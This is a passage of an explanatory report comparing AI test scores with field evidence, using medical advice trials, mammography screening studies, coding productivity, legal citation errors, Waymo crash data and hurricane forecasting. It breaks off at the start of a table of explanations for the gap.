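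METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. The refusals also suggest this, since people seldom turn down paid work to keep a tool that doesn't help them. But they are weak evidence about speed, because developers in the first trial mistakenly thought AI was saving them time, and many kept using Cursor afterwards.

### Why trial results date quickly

Unlike a benchmark, a trial measures what difference a system makes compared with what people would have done without it. Without a control group, the Oxford team's 34.5% might have looked like a modest benefit to people who knew little about medicine. If METR had relied on its developers' own estimates, it would have reported that AI saved them a fifth of their time. Testing the model alone could not have corrected either impression, however realistic the tasks.

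Randomised trials are slow. GPT-4o had been available for 21 months when the Oxford results appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Penda's trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper the following June. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their result describes one moment and that newer models will probably do better. METR published its first trial within weeks of finishing it, but by August developers were already moving to agents that work alone for long periods.

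Control groups also become outdated. The Oxford controls could use any source, and a search engine may now show an AI-generated answer to a question about symptoms above its list of websites. METR let its developers use search engines even on tasks where it forbade AI. As AI spreads into ordinary tools, people who work without it become harder to find, and trials increasingly compare one AI system with another.

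Findings about people will probably stay true longer than findings about models. Patients will keep leaving out symptoms, and busy clinicians will keep dismissing alerts. But these habits depend partly on design, as Google's interviewing chatbots and Penda's coaching showed.

### The dates for medical advice

The mastery date for medical exam questions is 2023, when the best models reached the level usually given for experts. Using the pass mark instead would move the date to 2022, but the pass mark is a minimum for new doctors, not the score of any group of people.

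Medical advice has no field-evidence date yet. A lenient standard for advice given directly to the public is that people judge their illness better with a model than with a search engine. The models in the Oxford trial did not meet this standard, and Google's study of Fitbit users did not make the comparison. AMIE diagnosed patients to a high standard in a real clinic, but a physician was watching. Penda's trials of assistants for clinicians give evidence of better records and no visible harm, but not of better health. The lag has therefore lasted about three years so far.

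People began using chatbots for medical advice without supervision before any of this evidence existed. They could ask ChatGPT about their symptoms from its release in November 2022, about a year before models clearly passed the expert level on exams. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that up to one in five questions to chatbots now concerns medical knowledge, and by January 2026 OpenAI was offering consumers a service made for such questions. In clinics such as Penda's, by contrast, a clinician still makes every decision.

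## Radiology in practice: screening records and trials

Penda's trial followed its patients for 14 days, but in breast cancer screening, researchers can check cancer registers years later to see which women had the disease. US radiologists have used detection software since 1998. The first generation did well in tests but brought patients no measurable benefit. A newer system has passed a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, although at least one radiologist still read every mammogram (breast X-ray).

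### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a mammogram that may be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Early studies supporting CAD measured how many cancers it marked on films that researchers had selected. The FDA approved CAD in 1998, and Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began paying for it in 2001. By 2003 the payment was $19.13 per mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

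Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. Mousa gives about the same share for the whole country in 2010.

Mousa also describes a study of CAD in ordinary practice, which covered about 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD in that period. Their radiologists then recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and took about 20% more biopsies, but the number of cancers they found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after). Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study could have missed a modest improvement,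 and the radiologists were new to the software.

Lehman and colleagues answered both objections with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with CAD and without it. Their sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. With CAD, they found more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that in some women would never become dangerous.

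The good test results did not carry over to practice, largely because cancer is rare among women who come for screening. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would help find one more cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to dismiss the false marks and still act on the correct one.

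According to research that Mousa cites, computer-aided detection (CAD) software led to 10% more recalls without finding more cancers, while a second radiologist found more cancers and slightly reduced recalls. Medicare stopped paying extra for CAD in 2018, 20 years after the FDA approved it.

### What readers did when the software stayed silent

CAD could also make readers miss cancers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, had 20 British film readers judge 60 cases with CAD, and 19 other readers judge the same cases without it. Half of the cases had cancer. The team deliberately chose many cancers that the software had missed, and readers recalled this share of them:

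| What CAD did with the cancer | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing on the films | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |

Readers apparently took unmarked films as a sign that the woman was healthy. This was fairly reasonable, because the software made about two marks per case and a case with none was more likely to be normal. All 20 readers had also used CAD in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody warned them that it would do worse this time. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before.

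The comparison was not randomised, because Alberdi and colleagues added the group without CAD only after seeing how badly the first group had done. It also exaggerates the effect on ordinary screening, because the software missed two thirds of the cancers in this set. In an earlier evaluation, it had marked about 90%. If readers lost 25 percentage points of sensitivity on the 10% of cancers the software missed, their overall sensitivity would fall by 2.5 points. Even that loss could cancel out a small gain from the correct marks.

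There is some sign of the same effect in practice. In the study by Lehman and colleagues, 107 of the radiologists read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this result comes from a subgroup.

### Test scores and accuracy on live patients

Test films may also be a poor measure of the radiologists themselves. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammographers that found no meaningful link between their accuracy on a test set and on live patients. However, *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same study found no link for sensitivity but a moderate correlation of 0.41 for specificity. Radiologists who raised few false alarms on the test therefore tended to raise few at work.

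Miglioretti and colleagues repeated the comparison with 83 radiologists and several test sets of about 110 mammograms each. Scores on sets with 30 cancers were almost unrelated to performance in practice. The relationship was stronger for sets with 15 cancers that were harder to see, with a correlation of 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity.

The records of practice were also imprecise, so the weak correlations do not prove that the tests were bad. The radiologists whose sensitivity the study could measure had seen an average of only 26 cancers in three years. With so few, chance alone would typically move a radiologist's measured sensitivity by six or seven percentage points. Still, a test set rich in obvious cancers is a doubtful human baseline, because an AI system that beats radiologists on it may not beat them in practice.

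### The Swedish trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could identify which mammograms need only one reader. Four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

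In the AI group, the Transpara system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves. This made it harder to skip the search and check only the marks, though the radiologists could see the risk score from the start.

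| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which then went to the usual two readers, so a clinic that cuts staff to match the lower workload still needs some in reserve. The trial used 16 radiologists and one manufacturer's X-ray machines, so other programmes can be less confident of getting the same results.

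### Why interval cancers matter

Finding more cancers at screening does not always help patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating them exposes her to surgery or radiation without benefit. A system that found only these cancers could have an excellent detection rate without helping any patients.

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They include cancers that the readers overlooked and some that grew quickly after the screening. If an AI system finds more of the cancers that matter, fewer should appear between screenings. Counting interval cancers takes years, so MASAI's main result came long after its detection rates.

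Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The team had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the result narrowly met their standard. Penda's trial and Microsoft's translation study set no such margin.

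The MASAI trial showed that the programme could cut radiologists' readings by 44% without letting interval cancers rise beyond the agreed margin. Lund University, which ran the trial, announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The count was lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even if it is harmless. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining difference of about 65 may include cancers that would have appeared later, cancers that would never have caused trouble, and chance variation between the groups.

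There is reason to think that many of the 76 extra cancers mattered, since 53 were invasive and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the ducts. The next screening round could provide better evidence, because if AI caught cancers early, there should be fewer left to find in those women.

### The German study of everyday use

MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by the time it finished, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a larger but less controlled study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's screening programme. Its 119 radiologists used machines from five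 manufacturers and decided for each examination whether to use the AI software, Vara.

Vara labelled 56.7% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. Only 1.5% of examinations were suspicious enough to trigger it, whereas the old CAD software made about two marks on every case. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

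Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with slightly fewer recalls. These figures depend on a statistical correction, because some radiologists read the examinations labelled normal in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly for its better zoom function. Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was higher with AI. Several checks supported the correction, but MASAI avoided the problem by using random assignment.

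Much of PRAIM's increase came from cancers confined to the ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no results on interval cancers when it was published, so it cannot show how many of the additional diagnoses helped the women who received them.

PRAIM's results also give some idea of what would happen if nobody read the examinations that the software labelled normal. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had this label, and 20 of them had cancer. Without a human reading, screening would have missed those 20 cancers, but the other 1,885 women would have avoided a recall. Radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read an examination labelled normal, so with two readers it would take about 170 hours of their combined time to find each of the 20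 cancers. Health services might reasonably disagree about whether this is a good use of radiologists' time. This estimate comes from examinations that people did read, and it leaves out any cancers that both they and the software missed.

Newer software still needs checking at each site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the system detected 54.1% of cancers, counting those found over the next 39 months, while the first of the usual two readers detected 43.7%. The team also ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. These cases differed enough from the stored ones that the team had to reset the system's threshold for flagging a case.

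### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning, the method behind modern AI, to do the job better within five to ten years, a period that has now passed. Mousa reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015, and the share of unfilled jobs was the highest on record.

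GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) cites a US government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Hinton has since said his 2016 remarks were too broad. Training a radiologist takes at least five years after medical school, so hospitals that followed the advice would have had fewer new radiologists from about 2021, during a shortage.

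By February 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists use AI in some way. But in a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Employment of radiologists could grow even if the software worked perfectly, because making a service faster can increase demand for it. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Hinton's forecast about the software's ability has held up better than his advice about training radiologists, at least for tasks such as reading screening mammograms.

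### Licensing, insurance and the rest of the job

US law also slows the use of autonomous systems. For most imaging software, a licensed physician must read the scan and sign the report. A company that retrains an approved model needs new approval, Mousa notes, so the products hospitals can buy tend to be older than the best available models.

Malpractice insurance is another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that faulty software could harm many patients at once. Many contracts now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening system, gets around this by compensating clinics for damages from the software's mistakes if they followed the FDA label.

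These obstacles are partly related to reliability. Insurers that refuse to cover an autonomous system do so partly because they lack good data on how often it fails. With that data, they could set a price. But better software alone won't change the contract, because somebody also has to collect the evidence and persuade the insurer.

Even software that read scans perfectly would leave radiologists' other work in place. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved their reading time, they would save 18% of their working day. The saving would be larger for radiologists who work remotely and do little besides read scans.

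### Are the rules now the main obstacle?

In 2026 Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, argued that hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". Health system leaders who share this view cite cost savings and AI's results in screening mammography, and they consider regulation the main obstacle.

*Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* is a reply by Seth, a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists. Seth argues that most AI tools look for a single finding, while a radiologist has to examine many organs and interpret the findings in light of the patient's history. If a hospital removes the radiologist, it is also unclear who is responsible for a mistake, because software vendors disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis. And the savings would be small, since radiologists'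 salaries make up less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs.

Seth's point about judgment is strongest for complicated scans and weakest for screening mammograms, where the reader mainly decides whether to recall the woman. The point may also weaken for other scans as models such as RADAR, which looks for 146 findings, become common. The question of responsibility is a good reason for hospitals to be careful, but it concerns law and contracts and would apply even if the software made fewer mistakes than people.

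A more basic problem with Katz's argument is that neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested having no radiologist read an examination. At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, and the saving came mostly from dropping the second reader. US clinics generally have only one reader, so replacing that person would leave none. If the rules were relaxed, hospitals could do this, but they would still not know whether it was safe.

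### The dates for assisted and autonomous reading

For screening mammograms, a reasonable mastery date is 2019, when Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues reported that an earlier version of Transpara matched the average of 101 radiologists on stored images. The other dates depend on whether a radiologist still reads the mammogram:

| Use | Mastery date | Field-evidence date | Unsupervised-use date |
|---|---|---|---|
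| Assisted reading | 2019 | January 2026 | Does not apply |
| Autonomous reading | 2019 | None yet | None yet in the US |

The lag for assisted reading was about seven years, but much of that was the time it took to run the trial. MASAI enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and researchers then had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. The software version that met the standard in 2026 was the one the trial had used from the start, so it was good enough within about two years of the mastery date, although researchers needed almost five more years to establish this.

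CAD was in routine assisted use for most of two decades but has no field-evidence date. For autonomous reading, the lag is also about seven years so far. Ending it would take a trial in which no human reads the low-risk mammograms and enough women are followed for long enough to count the interval cancers.

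## Records of use in software, law, driving and weather forecasting

The Swedish screening trial followed more than 100,000 women, but even a trial that large can miss a rare failure. If a system never fails in *n* cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 100,000 cases, that is about one failure in 33,000. Systems in daily use handle far more cases, so records of their use can show failures too rare for a trial to catch.

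Records of use do not show what would have happened without the AI system, so researchers need a comparison, such as human drivers in the same city or the same programmers before they had AI. How trustworthy the records are depends mostly on how good that comparison is. The comparison is excellent for hurricane forecasts, fairly good for driverless cars, and missing for legal work.

### Software: more pull requests, few more releases

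In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

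AI may not have caused all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for company-wide changes in each month, and estimated a 46% increase at April 2026 levels of use. Other methods gave smaller average effects, in one case 14%. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In projects started before 2022, it was about 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's finding that AI did not speed up experienced developers on large, mature projects in early 2025.

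The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, did not rise. This is some evidence that the additional code was no worse, but a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and chooses to remove the change instead of patching it. He and colleagues also found no sign that AI-written changes needed more bug fixes in the next two weeks. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but their data do not cover outages or code that is hard to maintain.

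People also examined less of the code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Some faults that a human reviewer would once have caught may now go unnoticed, which would also keep reverts low. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in a wider sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, where human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both AI-written and other code.

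Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several later stages as well. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier, many of whom would not yet have had the same tools. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents produced this much more than they would have without them:

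| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The two studies roughly agree on pull requests, which about doubled in one and rose 2.5 times in the other. The 30% figure is much lower because it counts finished versions. Before a release, people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and check that they work together, and AI has sped up these steps much less than coding.

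Demirer and colleagues quantify this bottleneck by estimating an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. If the two inputs had equal weight in their formula, doubling the code while human effort stayed the same would raise output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

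A count of releases can understate progress, because a team that publishes a new version every month makes 12 releases a year however much each one contains. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen, while total use of apps in their first three months had not. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which is what the company in the first study makes.

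Neither study directly measures whether the code works, so neither shows when it becomes reliable. A company can avoid the bottleneck by letting software approve changes, as the company in the first study partly did, but it then needs a better warning of faults than the revert rate.

### Law: the bar exam and invented citations

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the test for new US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It scored 298 out of 400, and most states that use this exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

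GPT-4 clearly passed the bar exam, but its reported top-10% ranking is less clear. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) points out that this figure fits results from February sittings in Illinois, where many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time takers, and at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays among those who passed. GPT-4 therefore did better overall than a typical first-time candidate but not quite as well as a typical new lawyer, and it was weakest on the essays, the part of the exam closest to what lawyers do.

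Bar exam candidates also don't have to find and cite real court decisions, which lawyers do in most of their filings. Language models can produce convincing citations to nonexistent cases. Legal publishers tried to prevent this with tools that first retrieve real documents and then write an answer from them. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that such tools still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

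Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim. They tested the tools in 2024 and included trick questions with false premises, so the hallucination rate for today's tools on ordinary questions is probably lower. A real case that does not support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one, because a lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists but has to read it to see whether it supports the argument.

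The best-known record of such errors in practice is the legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions in cases where a party relied on false material produced by AI, usually invented citations. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in May 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 that December. By June 2026 there were 1,600 cases from 35 countries, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The software vendor Vaquill gives the total on 10 October as 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States.

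These totals imply about 150 new cases a month both before and after June 2026, so the rapid growth of 2025 may have levelled off. But the database relies partly on volunteers to report cases, and courts can take months to rule, so a real change would show up late.

The count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and other litigants prepare with AI. If they filed one million such documents in a year and 0.1% contained an invented citation, there would be 1,000 bad filings. If they filed four million the next year and the share fell to 0.05%, there would be 2,000, so the count would double while the error rate halved. Charlotin notes that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. It misses every false citation that no judge noticed or wrote about.

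The record shows that people often fail to check AI output. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn observes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers. In each of these cases, the person who filed the document was responsible for its contents, so the AI was supposed to be assisting them. They skipped the check even though it would have taken little effort.

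### Driving: from a closed course to 271 million miles

In November 2007 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, at a closed air force base in California. Eleven cars had six hours to cover about 60 miles while obeying traffic laws, merging, parking and taking turns at intersections. They shared the roads with one another and with cars driven by professionals. Six driverless cars finished, and the winner, from Carnegie Mellon University, averaged about 14 miles per hour.

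The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and DARPA did not measure how well people drove it. An ordinary driver would presumably have finished without trouble. The race is therefore a weak basis for a mastery date, but it was the first time cars passed a public test of driving in traffic with no one at the wheel.

Google started its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. In September 2026, the service provided about 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*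 (2026).

These cars are hard to compare with human drivers. Until 2025, operators had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people fail to report around half of all crashes. IIHS therefore took the reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few crashes.

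Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Some adjustments in Waymo's calculation could have favoured its cars. The company raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its taxis drive most, which is reasonable because dense areas have more crashes.

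Empty cars may also bias the comparison. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. This would lower Waymo's injury rate even if its cars crashed as often as human drivers do. But crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, and airbag deployment depends much less on whether anyone is inside, so empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

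The figures for human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The comparison is right for judging whether a city's roads become safer when Waymo's cars replace average drivers, but it does not show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

IIHS and Waymo used the same federal crash reports, so their agreement on injury crashes helps check the analysis but does not add independent data. The results also do not apply to other companies. Cruise, for example, had 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police, but it did not publish its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate its crash rate.

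This evidence could only have come from years of use. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury per million miles, so a driverless car would have to go about 14 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it does better. Waymo's first peer-reviewed comparison, published in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found significantly fewer injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only one or two serious ones over that distance. A second study, covering 56.7 million miles, had enough data to report 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Deaths occur only a little over once per 100 million miles on US roads, so even 271 million miles is too few for a precise comparison.

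### Where and when the cars can drive

Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. IIHS classifies them as Level 4, meaning that they can drive without supervision, but only under certain conditions; no car can yet do so under all conditions.

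These limits mattered in November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes one incident in which three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. It had already halted them in California once that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

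Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, though that may have been luck, so the incidents would not have affected any of the three rates in Waymo's table. Because crash rates measure harm that has already happened, a regulator that waited for the injury figures would have acted too late.

The cars also share faults because they run the same software. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. A software update can correct every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers, but only if the correction works. In late 2025 Waymo released an update to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after the company said the update was in place, according to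 Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo's cars have therefore met a reasonable standard for injury crashes on city streets in warm places, which took 17 years from the Urban Challenge. It is still unclear whether they handle unusual instructions from police, road crews and school buses well enough, and there is not yet comparable evidence for freeways.

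### Weather: a hurricane model that beat the official forecast

The US National Hurricane Center publishes an official forecast of each storm's path, or track. It scores the forecast by the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. For decades its forecasters relied mainly on models that simulate the physics of the atmosphere.

Google DeepMind's cyclone model, which learned from past weather, produces up to 50 scenarios for a storm as far as 15 days ahead. In the company's tests, its five-day track predictions were on average 140 kilometres closer to the storm's true position than those of the leading European system, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind AI Cyclone Model Enters National Hurricane Center’s Operational Workflow*. The National Hurricane Center began using the model during the 2025 season.

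The model did as well on new storms as the tests had suggested. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it had the most accurate track forecasts of the 2025 Atlantic season, with the official forecast second. More surprisingly, it also beat the official forecast of storm strength over most periods. In 2026 it was ahead of the official track forecasts again through 6 September, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The rest of the season could still change the margin, but a lead over two seasons is unlikely to be luck. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the improvement as about an extra day of warning, since the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones.

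The lag was short because testing a model on past storms is nearly the same as using it to forecast current ones. The model starts from a description of the atmosphere at a given time, predicts the storm's path and strength, and is scored against what the storm did. These steps are the same for past and current storms. Medical exam questions, by contrast, leave out the work of taking a patient's history.

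Tests on past storms differ somewhat from live forecasting. A live forecast can use only observations that arrived by the deadline, while a test can accidentally include data that arrived later. Storms may also behave differently as the oceans warm. These differences are still small compared with those between two hospitals' X-ray archives.

Field evidence is also unusually easy to collect. Researchers can score a five-day forecast after five days, while the Swedish screening trial needed years. The Hurricane Center already scores its own forecasts and those of the main models every year. Because a forecast does not change the storm, the center can run a new model beside the old ones and compare them on the same cases without risk to anyone. Researchers can therefore use weather records to see how accurate forecasts would have been without the new model.

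The center's forecasters, however, can see the model's predictions before they issue their own, so the comparison is between AI and people who have its help. The model has probably improved the official forecast. The forecasters still came second, which suggests that their departures from the model made the track slightly worse on average. Some of these departures serve a purpose that the score does not measure. Forecasters avoid large swings from one forecast to the next, because officials and residents act on each one and may stop trusting a track that jumps back and forth.

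Forecasters must also decide when to issue warnings and explain the dangers of flooding and storm surge, work that a track score does not measure. For the 2026 season, the center planned to keep using the model alongside traditional ones, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking*. This is still assisted use, even though the model now predicts storm tracks more accurately than the people who check it.

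### The dates for law, driving and hurricane tracks

| Field | Mastery date | Field-evidence date | Unsupervised-use date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work | 2023, compared with bar exam candidates | None yet | None that courts accept |
| Driving on city streets | 2007, without a human baseline | 2024, for injury crashes | 2020 |
| Hurricane tracks | 2025 | 2025 | None yet |

For hurricanes, the first two dates are the same because the 2025 season was also the first full comparison with the official human forecast. The lag for legal work has lasted more than three years and has not ended. Some people have filed AI output without checking it since 2023, but judges treat this as misconduct.

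In driving, unsupervised use came 13 years after the Urban Challenge, and field evidence came after 17. The lag would be shorter if measured from a more demanding test. Waymo's public service began four years before the first peer-reviewed comparison because the company could not have shown that injuries were rare without driving millions of miles. Regulators had to allow the cars onto the streets on weaker evidence, and they face the same problem again with freeways.

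## Explanations of the gap compared with the evidence

Hurricane tracks had no lag, assisted mammogram reading had one of about seven years, and the lag for legal work is still open. A good explanation of the gap has to account for these differences as well as for the failures. Researchers offer seven main ones, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
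|---|---|
| The test measures something other than the job | Grading the same output by the job's standard lowers the score |
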